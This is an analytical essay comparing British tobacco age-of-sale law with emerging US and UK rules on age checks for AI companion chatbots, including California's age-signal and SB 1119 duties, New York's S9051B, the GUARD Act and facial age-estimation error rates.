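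App store accountability laws will also take effect in Alabama on 1 January 2027 and in Louisiana on 1 July 2027, according to Wiley's *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026).

A law of this kind gives the girl's mother a real decision, and it needs the cooperation of only a few large companies. It is weaker for chatbots because the store has little left to do once the mother agrees. The girl may then talk to Wren every night for a year, and only Wren's maker can respond to what happens in those conversations. The girl can also avoid the store altogether if Wren works in a web browser.

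### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, assigns the first step to the operating system. The legislature amended the act in September 2026 through AB 1856, whose final text CalMatters (2026) reproduces.

When someone sets up a new phone or computer, the operating system must require the account holder, who must be an adult or the user's parent, to enter the age or birth date of the device's main user. It converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. An app's owner must request the bracket when a user downloads and launches the app. For the girl in the example, Wren's maker would receive "13 to 15" but not her name or date of birth.

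California doesn't require anyone to check the age an account holder enters. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* contrasts this with Texas and Utah, where the store must verify age by a commercially reasonable or available method. California's approach collects less data and depends more on parents. It also reaches existing phones slowly, because the operating system has until 1 July 2027 to offer a way of entering an age on devices set up before 2027. Even then, the Act requires only that the operating system "allow" the account holder to enter one. If the girl's mother set up the phone in 2025 and ignores the new screen, Wren's maker may never receive an age bracket.

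The legislature considered extending the duty to browsers and website operators but dropped the idea, according to ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026). The seller of a companion offered only through a website therefore has no age signal to request.

Deployers elsewhere can choose to ask for similar information. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Federal judge halts Texas App Store age verification law* reported that Apple would keep its Declared Age Range tool available worldwide. The tool gives an app an age range instead of a birth date.

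### What the signal does to the deployer's liability

Many American laws on children's data and online services apply only if a company has actual knowledge that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. California's Act treats Wren's maker as knowing the girl's age range once it receives the signal "13 to 15", even if it deliberately ignores the signal. The same applies when she logs in to her account on Wren's website from that phone.

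Kelley Drye observes that the Act doesn't say what a company must do with this knowledge. The consequences come from other laws, such as California's statute on companion chatbots or its privacy law. The California Legislature's analysis of AB 1043 cites the privacy law as an example, because its limits on selling minors' data apply only when a business actually knows their age. In a state that had the signal but no duty towards minors, deployers would know users' ages but could carry on as before.

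A deployer can also rely on the signal when it is wrong. Suppose the girl's phone used to be her mother's and still has her mother's birth date, so it reports an adult. California doesn't hold a company liable for a mistaken signal if the company made a good-faith effort to comply with the Act. The Act also doesn't create liability when someone other than the main user borrows a device (full text at GovBuddy, *AB 1856*, 2026).

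Despite this protection, a company that holds "clear and convincing" internal information that the user's age differs from the signal must use that information instead. Companion apps are unusually likely to hold such information. Wren may store the girl's birthday so that its character can congratulate her, and her messages may mention her school year every week. Courts will have to decide how much chat evidence is enough, because a single remark that she is fourteen might be a joke and the Act's only examples concern information from the account holder. But a deployer whose own database records her fifteenth birthday would struggle to argue that it believed the phone's age signal.

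Utah resolves the conflict more simply. When an app's maker first sets its safety defaults, it must use the lower of the store's age category and its own. Utah's protection for good-faith reliance is narrower, covering only claims under the app-store law, so an "adult" signal from the store would not protect Wren's maker from a claim for negligence or for breach of a separate chatbot statute. This narrower protection is the better rule for a drafter to copy. The signal should count as evidence that the deployer took care, but only until the deployer has good reason to think the signal is wrong.

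Both states restrict what Wren's maker can do with the age signal, which may cause problems because Wren's replies come from another company's model. Utah forbids an app's maker to share the store's age data "with any person", and California forbids sharing it with a third party for a purpose the Act doesn't require. Telling that model that the user is between 13 and 15 would arguably disclose the signal to the model's developer, which is probably the company best able to make the replies suitable. Wren's maker could avoid the problem by instructing the model on content, for example to refuse romantic role play, without giving the user's age. A law written for chatbots should permit the disclosure but forbid the developer to use the age data for anything else.

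### General chatbots, games and social networks

If the girl confides in ChatGPT instead of Wren, OpenAI is plainly the seller, but a law limited to AI companions would not apply. It would be safer to treat every chatbot supplier as a potential seller and let its duties depend on what its product does. The age-signal laws already work this way, since they cover apps in general, not only companions.

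Users also create companions by writing a character's name and personality for a general chatbot or a platform such as Character.AI. That user may be a teenager who has no control over the model, the memory or anyone's account, so the platform should count as the seller. California's Act leads to a similar result. It does not treat services that distribute add-ons running only inside another app as app stores, so a catalogue of characters is not an app store, and the owner of the host app keeps the duty to request an age signal.

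A parent's consent can go out of date. Suppose the girl's mother approved a farming game last year, and an update now adds a character who talks to players as a friend and remembers what they say. Under the Texas law, a change that "materially changes the functionality or user experience" of an app is significant, and the Fifth Circuit read this as covering changes that could affect whether a parent lets a child keep using it. The store would have to ask her mother again. Utah deleted a similar provision in its 2026 amendments, so an update that adds a companion there requires new consent only if it also makes another listed change, such as altering the types of data the app collects or its age rating, or introducing advertising for the first time. The update may well do so, but the Texas wording is better for chatbots.

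The publisher of a game with an AI character is the seller of that character, even if it rents the technology, because players meet the character as part of the game. A social network that lets an outside company run a companion on its platform is more like a publican with a cigarette machine. The outside company supplies the product, and the network can remove it or restrict it to adult accounts. Meta is both the supplier and the network when it puts its own companions into Instagram.

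### Providers in other countries

Wren's maker might have no office, staff or bank account in the country where the girl lives. A statute can still apply to it by covering any service offered to users in that country. Utah's applies to anyone, anywhere, who owns an app available through a store in the state. Collecting a fine is harder. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 under the UK's Online Safety Act for ignoring its requests for information, and 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay.

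At that point the other companies in the chain are more useful than they were for checking ages. An app store can remove Wren, and a payment provider can cut off its income. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom ask a court for such orders against companies that support a service that breaks the Act's rules and, in the most serious cases, against companies that provide access to it. These orders work best against a paid app and worst against a free website. A legislature can also require foreign suppliers to name a legal representative inside the country, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does, but a company that intends to ignore the law will ignore this requirement too.

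### Models that run on the user's own machine

Some developers publish their models as files that anyone can download. If the girl copies one onto a laptop and runs it with a free program, her messages never leave the laptop. She has no account for a deployer to close, and the developer doesn't know that she exists. Nobody supplies the conversation the way Wren's maker does.

Earlier, the developer published the model, a website hosted the file, and someone wrote the program that runs it. Under California's Act, the program may count as an application if she gets it from an app store, in which case its owner must request her age bracket. The Act excludes software components that aren't offered to consumers as stand-alone apps, which probably leaves out the model file. It also exempts those who distribute an operating system under licences that let anyone copy and modify it, so a laptop running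 such a system may send no age signal.

Offering an AI companion for download closely resembles a tobacco sale, because the supplier hands over a finished product once and has no control over it afterwards. A law could therefore impose a duty at the point of download on anyone who offers a ready-made companion for home use, with a character already written and no technical skill needed, since that supplier knows what the product is for. Age checks on every general-purpose model file would be hard to justify, because they would mostly inconvenience adult programmers and researchers, and copies would remain available elsewhere. A determined fifteen-year-old will still be able to build her own companion, and the law cannot treat anyone else as its seller.

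## Deciding what the seller must know or do

Under the 1933 rule, a shopkeeper who sold cigarettes to a fifteen-year-old boy committed no offence if the boy looked eighteen. After 1 March 1992, the same sale was an offence unless the shopkeeper could prove that he had been careful. Neither version of the rule required the prosecution to show that he knew the boy's age. Some American chatbot laws depend on what the provider knows about a user's age, which may give the provider a reason not to find out.

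### From apparent age to actual age

The word "apparently" in the 1908 and 1933 Acts set an objective test. In the 2010 cigarette-machine case, the High Court recorded that both sides accepted the word referred to how old the buyer would look to an ordinary or reasonable person. A shopkeeper could not excuse a sale by saying he was bad at guessing ages, but he was safe if he served a tall boy with a deep voice who seemed old enough.

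Herbert Samuel presented the word "apparently" as a protection for the trade. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1908) reports his argument that a flat ban on selling to children under sixteen would be very hard on the tobacconist, who would have no protection. With "apparently" in the clause, the tobacconist could reply that the boy had looked older. Samuel pointed to the same word in existing laws on pawnbrokers, spirits and metal dealers.

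This standard left the child to bear the risk of a seller's honest mistake. If a boy would have deceived any reasonable shopkeeper, he could buy cigarettes and nobody was held responsible for the sale.

The 1991 amendments moved that risk to the seller by making the offence depend on the buyer's actual age. Liability is now strict, so the seller can be convicted regardless of what he knew or intended, unless he proves the due diligence defence. Roughly, he must show that he set up precautions, such as asking for identification, and made sure that his staff followed them. If the defence succeeds, the child bears the risk again, as in 1933. Courts have since had to decide how much a large retailer must prove, for example in *Wm Morrison Supermarkets v Reading Borough Council* (2012).

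Mr Justice Mitting read the amended section this way in the cigarette-machine case, but he decided only that a sale from a machine is "capable of being" an offence under section 7(1). He sent the case back to the magistrates without considering whether Sinclair Collis had done enough to use the defence.

Mitting also noticed that the 1933 Act had added "apparently" to the provision on machines, where nobody was looking at the buyer. That undermined the company's argument that the word was meant for sellers who could judge a customer's age in person. A court could therefore apply an apparent-age test to a chatbot, although it would have to judge apparent age from the user's words.

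### Banbury's careful and careless shopkeepers

Sir Frederick Banbury thought the clause would not work in a shop because a tobacconist could not tell how old a boy was by looking at him. He told the House that some boys of sixteen at his school had moustaches and others looked eleven or twelve. According to Hansard, he predicted that "the conscientious shopkeeper would be hit", while one who cared nothing for the law would do a lot of business and probably never be found out.

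The due diligence defence largely resolves his worry about the honest seller who looks at a customer and misjudges their age. That seller can now avoid conviction, but he has to pay for training and keep records in case he needs to prove he took care.

A defence for sellers who take precautions does much less about the careless competitor, who doesn't need one until somebody catches him. Removing the word "apparently" helps more. Under the old wording, an officer who sent a mature-looking fifteen-year-old into a shop might fail to prove an offence, because the shopkeeper could say she looked old enough. Under the new wording, the sale is an offence and the shopkeeper has to explain his precautions. Mitting thought the 1991 changes seemed intended to make prosecution easier. But someone still has to send the fifteen-year-old in, and Banbury was right about places where nobody does.

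Chatbots make the problem worse because customers can switch suppliers more easily. If one companion app requires a face scan and its rival requires only a date of birth, an adult who dislikes the scan or a child who would fail it can switch in a minute.

### The defence in the 2026 Act

Under the *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026*, a seller has a defence if he took the steps specified in regulations to check the customer's date of birth, or if he otherwise took all reasonable steps.

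Under the defence based on specified steps, the government, rather than the seller, accepts the risk that its chosen method will sometimes fail. Suppose the regulations specify checking a passport, and a seventeen-year-old produces an excellent forgery. A shopkeeper who checked it properly has a complete defence and doesn't have to persuade magistrates that a passport check was enough. A seller can still use another method, but he won't know whether it was good enough until a court decides.

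That certainty would help chatbot providers, especially a small company like the maker of Wren, the imaginary companion app in the previous section, which could buy an approved check and stop worrying about whether it was adequate. But an approved list goes out of date quickly. Both Houses of Parliament must vote to approve the tobacco regulations, which is reasonable for passports but slow for software that may change every few months. A chatbot statute could avoid this problem by having the regulations set a maximum error rate instead of naming techniques.

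The Act requires less of private individuals. An adult who buys cigarettes for someone born too late to be sold them legally has a defence if he proves that he had "no reason to suspect" this. He must notice apparent signs of the person's age, but unlike the shop he doesn't have to investigate.

The law is stricter about vending machines. Since 29 October 2026, it has been an offence to manage premises where a tobacco vending machine is available for use, and the section contains no defence of reasonable steps. (Sales from such machines had been illegal in England since 2011.) The only exception to the ban on vape machines is for mental health hospitals that treat adults, if the machine is in an area meant wholly or mainly for inpatients. Staff there control who can reach the machine, so it doesn't need to check anybody's age. A chatbot is quite like the hospital machine if users must pass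 a proper age check before they can reach it, and like a banned machine if they don't.

### California's move away from actual knowledge

Twelve American states had passed some form of chatbot law by July 2026, according to LaCasse's article for the privacy association IAPP, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California has now tried two standards in a row.

California enacted its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 243*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to "operators", who make a companion chatbot available to users in the state. It defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an article for the law firm ZwillGen, points out that this definition probably covers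 some general chatbots. The law excludes customer service bots, certain video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants.

Some of SB 243's duties protect all users. An operator must have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and must warn users that companions may not suit some minors. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the law, notes that every user must see that warning. Three other duties apply only to a user the operator *knows* is a minor. The operator must tell that user they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content.

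SB 243 doesn't require an age check. An operator can treat a user as an adult if it never learns her age, so an operator that doesn't ask for ages may owe the three extra duties to almost no one. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*.

SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, replaces that approach from 1 January 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps the definition of a companion chatbot but lets the operator either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children.

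An operator that determines age must start with the age signal from the phone or app store. If that signal doesn't establish the user's age, for example because the person is using a web browser, the operator must meet the standard in California's 2024 law on social media feeds, which requires it to have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". Eichen and Leong report that the state attorney general's draft regulations under that law would accept facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether the user is a minor, but not self-declaration or age limits in terms of service. The attorney general proposed the regulations in May and aimed to finish them by the end of 2026.

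If the operator protects everyone instead, its adult users get the product designed for children. Long-term memory and push notifications are off by default. Sessions are limited to an hour and total use to two hours a day. The chatbot must not express romantic interest, claim to have feelings or encourage reliance on it for emotional support. The operator can't change the default settings unless it has "actual knowledge the user is not a child".

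SB 243 lets an operator that does not know a user's age supply the adult product, while SB 1119 requires the restricted product for any user whose age the operator has not checked or otherwise learned. SB 1119 therefore gives a company that earns money from long, intimate conversations a strong reason to find out which of its users are adults.

A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Those penalties require fault, so an operator that checked carefully and made a mistake shouldn't have to pay. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over breaches of most of the safety duties, but not over a failure to determine the child's age. Utah's app-store law has the same limit. A company that excludes minors only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

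SB 1119 deletes the three duties towards known minors on 1 January 2027, but most of their replacements don't start until 1 July. As written, a California operator that knows a user is fourteen will have fewer specific duties towards that user in spring 2027 than in December 2026. The suicide protocol remains in force throughout.

### New York's ban on features for unchecked users

New York's governor signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets minors use chatbots but requires operators to keep twelve "unsafe" features from them. These include claims to be human, flattery, sexual content and encouragement to keep conversations secret. The chatbot also can't use personal or health information the user revealed in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before.

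The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, including ChatGPT and Wren. It exempts internal business systems, and customer service, research and technical tools that can't respond on other topics.

The statute requires an operator to treat everyone of unknown age as a minor, even though it defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be a minor, a definition that resembles California's old rule. An operator may provide the unsafe features only if the user is not a covered minor *and* the operator has used a permitted method to determine that. An operator that hasn't checked fails the second condition even if the user is forty.

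The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a statement by a New York employers' group on an earlier version of the bill, objected that compulsory age checks contradicted the actual-knowledge standard. But the two can work together because they apply at different times, with the check coming first. If the operator checks properly and a minor still gets through, the actual-knowledge definition protects it, much as the specified-steps defence will protect a tobacconist who is fooled by a forged passport.

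The drafting is clumsy, though. Because the second condition uses the term "covered minor", it literally requires the operator to determine only that it doesn't *know* the user to be a minor, which any operator could do without checking the user's age. Another section resolves the problem by referring to a determination of the user's "minor or adult status". A drafter who copies the rule should write "minor" instead of "covered minor" in the second condition.

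An operator may determine a user's age only by methods allowed under the state's earlier law on addictive social media feeds and any further rules from the attorney general. Until such rules are in force, the method must reasonably guard against circumvention and keep as little information as possible. The operator must offer more than one method, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It may accept a user's statement that she is a minor, since users rarely have a reason to lie about that, but it may not accept her statement that she is an adult.

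The operator must delete age-check information immediately after attempting the check, unless another law requires the operator to keep it. This could make it hard for the operator to prove a year later that it checked a particular user. It will probably have to rely on evidence about its system in general, or on a bare record that the check took place, if the attorney general accepts that such a record isn't itself age-check information.

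Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. The law itself allows only the attorney general to enforce it. A contract that tries to shift liability to the user is void, so Wren's maker couldn't escape liability by making users promise they were adults.

People will argue more about what counts as unsafe than about the age checks. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, a chatbot that praises the essay of a user whose age it has not checked might be flattering her or assessing the essay accurately.

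### The federal GUARD Act

The GUARD Act would go further and keep minors off AI companions. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced its text before sending it to the full Senate on 11 May 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints both versions. The original would have required age verification for every chatbot. The committee's version would require it only for companions, while general chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human and not licensed professionals.

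That limit may exempt fewer products than it seems to. The replacement text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meets one of two further tests. One is that it shows affection or "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". A general assistant that responds warmly to a teenager's account of a break-up might well qualify.

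A provider would have to freeze every existing companion account on the day the Act took effect and restore it only after verifying that the user was an adult. It would also have to verify the age of new users and repeat the checks periodically. A user of unknown age would have no access, whereas under New York's law she would get a restricted product.

The bill lists government identification and bank records among acceptable evidence. It also lists age information from an operating system or app store, if based on verified identification. California's age signal usually comes from what the account holder typed, so it wouldn't fit that category. A provider could try to qualify it under the bill's last category, "any other commercially reasonable method", but would have to show that the signal can be used to determine whether a user is an adult, and a typed date of birth is not enough by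 itself.

The verification duty has no knowledge requirement. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 per violation, and a provider that hires another company to do the checks is still liable. Knowledge matters only for the bill's two criminal offences, which concern chatbots that expose minors to sexual material or urge them towards suicide or violence. These offences apply to a provider that knew of the danger or showed "reckless disregard" for it, and carry a fine of up to $250,000 per offence.

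As of early December 2026, the GUARD Act is still a bill. A Senate committee has advanced four other proposals on children's online safety, some of which cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* expected them to clash with a weaker package the House had already passed. On 17 November, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill. If the GUARD Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

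### Chatbots under the UK's Online Safety Act

The UK has no equivalent of section 7 for chatbots. The Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers services where people encounter other users' content, search services, and services that publish their own pornography. Ofcom explained in a November 2024 open letter that this includes some chatbots, such as those that let users share characters with one another or that search several websites. A companion that offers only its maker's own character, with no search and no pornography, fell outside the Act as Parliament passed it. If Wren added a gallery where users could publish characters, it would come within the Act, though a lonely fifteen-year-old might notice no difference.

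A covered service that children are likely to use must have proportionate systems to protect them. If it allows pornography, or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, it must normally use age verification or age estimation that is highly effective at telling children from adults. Asking users to state their own age doesn't count. The service must keep users of unknown age away from that material but can let them use the rest of the service. Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

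The provider is at fault if its system is inadequate, so one child getting through doesn't prove a breach. That makes the Act closer to the due diligence defence than to the tobacco offence itself.

In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. Those duties protect users of every age, so they wouldn't by themselves require Wren's maker to find out whether a user was fifteen. A provider should check how far the change has taken effect before it relies on being outside the Act.

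### A fifteen-year-old who says she is nineteen

Suppose that a fifteen-year-old opens an account with Wren and enters a date of birth that makes her nineteen. Three weeks later she tells its character that she is dreading her exams and is in Year 10, or tenth grade if she is American. Suppose also that Wren offers the adult version of its product, including features that the American laws restrict. The table shows when Wren's maker becomes liable under each standard, counting each reply as a sale for the tobacco rules. The third column covers the case where Wren uses an accepted age check and the check wrongly passes her.

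| Standard | Wren accepts her typed date of birth | A proper check wrongly passes her | She then mentions her school year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 1933 wording | Arguable | Not liable | Liable from the next reply |
| Tobacco, since 1992 | Liable from the first reply | Has a defence | Probably loses the defence |
| Tobacco, 2026 wording | Liable from the first reply | Has a defence | May keep the defence if the check was a specified one |
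| California, SB 243 | No extra duties | No extra duties | Liable once it "knows" |
| California, SB 1119 | In breach of the age-check duty | Probably not liable | Liable once its own information is strong enough |
| New York, S9051B | Liable from the first unsafe feature | Not liable | Liable once it has actual knowledge |
| GUARD Act (bill) | Liable when it opens the account | Not liable | Possibly not until it next verifies her |
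| Online Safety Act, if it applies | Liable if the service needed highly effective checks | Not liable for one error | Evidence that the system may be failing |

The wording works better than one might expect of a rule from 1933. A reasonable person who saw only the date of birth might believe it, but one who knew how often children lie about their age might not. After the remark about Year 10, she appears to be under sixteen to anyone who reads the conversation. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter that nobody at the company read it.

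Since 1992, the remark has mattered to the seller's defence instead. The maker of the product Wren uses is liable from the start because she is fifteen, and a box that accepts any date is hardly a reasonable precaution. A good face check would have given the maker a defence for the first three weeks, but the company would struggle to show all due diligence after ignoring her remark.

Under the 2026 wording, the specified-steps defence depends only on whether the seller took the steps, with no mention of information that arrives later. This hardly matters in a shop, where the customer leaves with the packet. But a chatbot provider could take the steps on the first evening, read a year of messages about school and still claim the defence. A law based on this wording should end the protection when the provider has good reason to doubt the result of the check.

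New York's law has a similar weakness. Once the girl has passed a permitted check, she becomes a covered minor only when the operator actually knows her age, so the actual-knowledge problem that the law avoids at sign-up returns in the fourth week. Under the GUARD Act, a provider must exclude her if the *verification process* determines that she is a minor, but a remark in conversation isn't obviously part of that process. The bill requires repeat checks but doesn't say how often. SB 1119 does better where it relies on the age signal, because the signal law requires an operator to use its own clear and convincing information. One mention of Year 10 may not meet that standard, but weekly complaints about homework probably would.

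### Whether an actual-knowledge rule rewards not looking

It does, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. As before, let *c* be the cost of checking one user and *p* the fraction of users who are minors, so that finding one minor costs *c*/*p*. Let *r* be the profit the provider loses by refusing her. If it doesn't check, it faces a penalty *F* for each minor it serves, with a probability *q* of ever having to pay. Assuming that the check catches every minor, a provider that cares only about money will check if

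*qF* > *c*/*p* + *r*.

If an age check costs $0.50, a quarter of a service's users are minors, and each minor brings in $20 of profit, checking costs the provider $22 per minor, which is $2 for four checks plus the $20 in lost profit. If one violation in a hundred leads to a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $2,200 per minor to make checking worthwhile. If only one in a thousand does, it has to exceed $22,000. California's $5,000 penalty for a negligent violation is enough in the first case but not in the second. Banbury's careless shopkeeper profits from not checking whenever the expected penalty is less than the cost of checking.

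An actual-knowledge rule sets *F* at zero as long as the provider doesn't know a user is a minor, so no fine, however large, will make it profitable to check. Checking leaves the company worse off, because it pays for the check, loses the customer and becomes liable for any minor it finds and continues to serve.

Defenders of the rule can reply that courts don't let people benefit from deliberate ignorance. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness can count as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that switches off a working age detector might meet that test, but one that never builds a detector probably wouldn't.

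A better argument for the rule is that the alternative could invade users' privacy. If a provider is liable for everything it might have inferred, it has a reason to search all users' private conversations for signs that they are underage. This includes the conversations of adults who chose a chatbot because they didn't want to confide in another person.

The law can reduce that pressure by holding the provider responsible only for information it already uses. If Wren stores the girl's school year so that its character can wish her luck in her exams, its maker shouldn't be able to claim that it didn't know her age. The same should apply if the maker sells advertising aimed at teenagers and includes her in the audience. A provider that keeps no such record and has done a proper age check would not have to start reading messages for clues to a user's age.

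Many state chatbot laws use a standard in between, under which duties begin when the operator knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor (Eichen and Leong). The member of Parliament for North Antrim suggested a similar standard for tobacco in 1908. Worried about sellers who posted cigarettes to customers they never saw, the member thought "good reason to believe" would be a better test than "apparently" (Hansard). Under this standard, Wren's maker would have duties after the remark about Year 10, but it wouldn't have to ask any questions on the first evening, when it has only a date of birth that the girl made up. Colorado's 2026 law avoids that weakness by requiring age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service.

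A chatbot statute should therefore require the provider to treat a user as a minor for any feature the law restricts until it has carried out an accepted age check. After that, the provider should have a defence for honest mistakes until information it has recorded or used gives it good reason to think the check was wrong.

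## Checking the age of a user who cannot be seen

Cigarette vending machines also sold to buyers whom the seller could not see. Any child with the right coins could use one, and Parliament tried to control the machines for about a hundred years before banning them. A chatbot provider has far better ways of checking age than a machine's owner had, but they all make mistakes, and stricter settings that stop more minors usually stop more adults too.

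### Cigarette machines, from court orders to a ban

Under the 1933 Act, magistrates could order precautions at a machine, or if necessary its removal, only once someone had complained and proved extensive use by people apparently under sixteen. Parliament tightened this rule twice by changing a few words. In 1986 it required magistrates to make an order once someone had proved the complaint. From 1 March 1992, according to the notes on amendments to the *Children and Young Persons Act, 1933*, it was enough to prove that the machine "has been used by any person" under sixteen, so a single under-age purchase could justify an order.

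*The Protection from Tobacco (Sales from Vending Machines) (England) Regulations 2010* (2010) ended sales from machines in England on 1 October 2011, and *The Protection from Tobacco (Sales from Vending Machines) (Wales) Regulations 2011* (2011) ended them in Wales on 1 February 2012. Northern Ireland followed in March 2012 and Scotland in April 2013. The trade had argued for the milder remedy of a machine that stayed locked until bar staff had looked at the customer and released it by remote control. The English Court of Appeal rejected Imperial Tobacco's legal challenge by two judges to one in 2011, a case covered in the House of Commons Library's *Prohibition of tobacco vending machines* (2017).

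In October, section 3 of the *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026* introduced a ban on keeping a machine available. This ban goes further because the prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone used the machine. The maximum fine is level 4, the same as for selling cigarettes to a child.

Parliament could ban cigarette machines and still let adults buy cigarettes over a counter. Chatbot providers don't see any of their users in person, so a ban on supplying unseen users would ban chatbots altogether. Providers therefore need an age check that works without a seller present. The cigarette machine trade never persuaded Parliament that it had one.

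### Online tobacco and vape sales

An online shop cannot see its customer either, but in English law the offence of selling tobacco to a minor covers its sales like any others, as does the vape offence in section 10 of the 2026 Act. The Act also provides for a licensing scheme in England, under which a business will need a licence for any premises from which it sends tobacco or vapes to customers.

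A seller who ships a parcel can check age twice, when the customer orders and when the courier delivers. American federal law requires both checks for cigarettes and, since 2021, for vapes. The seller must compare the buyer's details with a commercial database, and the person who accepts the parcel must show identification.

Rebecca Williams, Jason Derrick and Kurt Ribisl tested both stages before that law covered vapes. In their study, *Electronic Cigarette Sales to Minors via the Internet* (2015), eleven minors aged 14 to 17 in North Carolina placed supervised orders with 98 online sellers. State law there already required online sellers to check ages. Eighteen orders failed for reasons unrelated to age. Of the other 80, sellers rejected only five because of an age check, and 75 arrived. Couriers left 95% of the parcels at the door and never tried to check anyone's age.

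These results are old, and sellers may have improved since the federal rule took effect. But the second check did even worse than the first, probably because it depended on a courier who worked for another company and had little to lose. For the same reason, a chat provider that hires an outside firm to check ages should test that firm's work.

A chat provider also has no equivalent of an age check on delivery. It usually checks age once, at sign-up or when a user asks for adult features, and the person who passed the check may later hand the phone to a younger brother.

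### Typed dates and photographed documents

The cheapest check is to ask for a date of birth. It wrongly blocks almost no adults, because few of them claim to be children. How many minors it lets through depends on how many lie. Ofcom found in 2024 that 22% of British children aged 8 to 17 on social media had given an age of at least 18. Some of them had not meant to pose as adults. An eight-year-old who claims to be 13 to open an account will be listed as 18 five years later, at the age of 13.

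The 22% figure is probably too low for a chatbot with an adult version. Most social networks gave children little reason to claim to be eighteen rather than thirteen. If a companion app reserves its romantic characters for adults, the minors who most want those characters will be the most likely to lie about their age.

A typed birth date is still useful when it goes against the user's interest. Teenagers who tell ChatGPT at sign-up that they are under eighteen automatically get extra safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

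A document check relies on government-issued identification instead of the user's own statement of age. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software reads the date of birth and looks for signs of tampering. The service usually also asks for a live selfie and compares it with the photo on the document to check that the document belongs to the user. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes such a check by an outside company, Persona. The document must show the user's name, date of birth and face, but the user may cover its number.

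A fifteen-year-old with her own genuine passport cannot pass this check as an adult. Minors get through with someone else's document or a false one, so the false acceptance rate depends mostly on how well the software matches faces and detects forgeries. Adults fail if they have no suitable document, can't take a clear photograph or refuse to try. A supplier's published accuracy figure may exclude people who gave up, so a provider should ask for them to be counted.

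Document checks also work better for an age limit of eighteen than for one of thirteen. Most adults can prove they are over eighteen, but many thirteen-year-olds have no photo identification. If a general chatbot with a minimum age of thirteen required documents, it would exclude many children who are entitled to use it.

### Estimating age from a face

A facial age check uses a model trained on faces of known age. The model estimates the user's age from features that change as people grow older, and the service compares the estimate with a threshold. A well-designed system then deletes the photograph.

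Suppliers often advertise the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between estimated and true age. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age-estimation software on photographs from government files. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, reported that the lowest mean absolute error on one set of visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1. They warned that the measure is unsuitable for judging an age check, because an average can hide large overestimates. A model could usually be right to within a year and still let through one seventeen-year-old in ten by estimating their age as thirty.

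A more useful test is modeled on Challenge 25, the shop practice in which staff ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. The software passes people it estimates to be 25 or older and sends everyone else to another check. The table gives results for four programs from NIST's August 2025 update, with the challenge age set at 25 and at 28. The figures for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71.

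| Latest program from | 14-year-olds passed at 25 | 17-year-olds passed at 25 | 17-year-olds passed at 28 | Adults sent to another check at 25 | Adults sent to another check at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Yoti | 1.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Dermalog | 4.6% | 15.2% | 4.1% | 12.5% | 21.0% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 24.6% | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |

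The choice of program matters at least as much as the choice of threshold. At a challenge age of 25, the best program in the table passes about one in fifty seventeen-year-olds, while the worst passes half. A statute that permits "facial age estimation" without further requirements would allow either program.

Suppliers also improve quickly. By May 2026, a newer Dermalog program had the lowest false acceptance rate at a challenge age of 25 (1.7%, give or take one percentage point), according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. If that figure covers seventeen-year-olds, Dermalog cut its rate by almost 90% in nine months. A list of approved products from August 2025 would probably have left it out.

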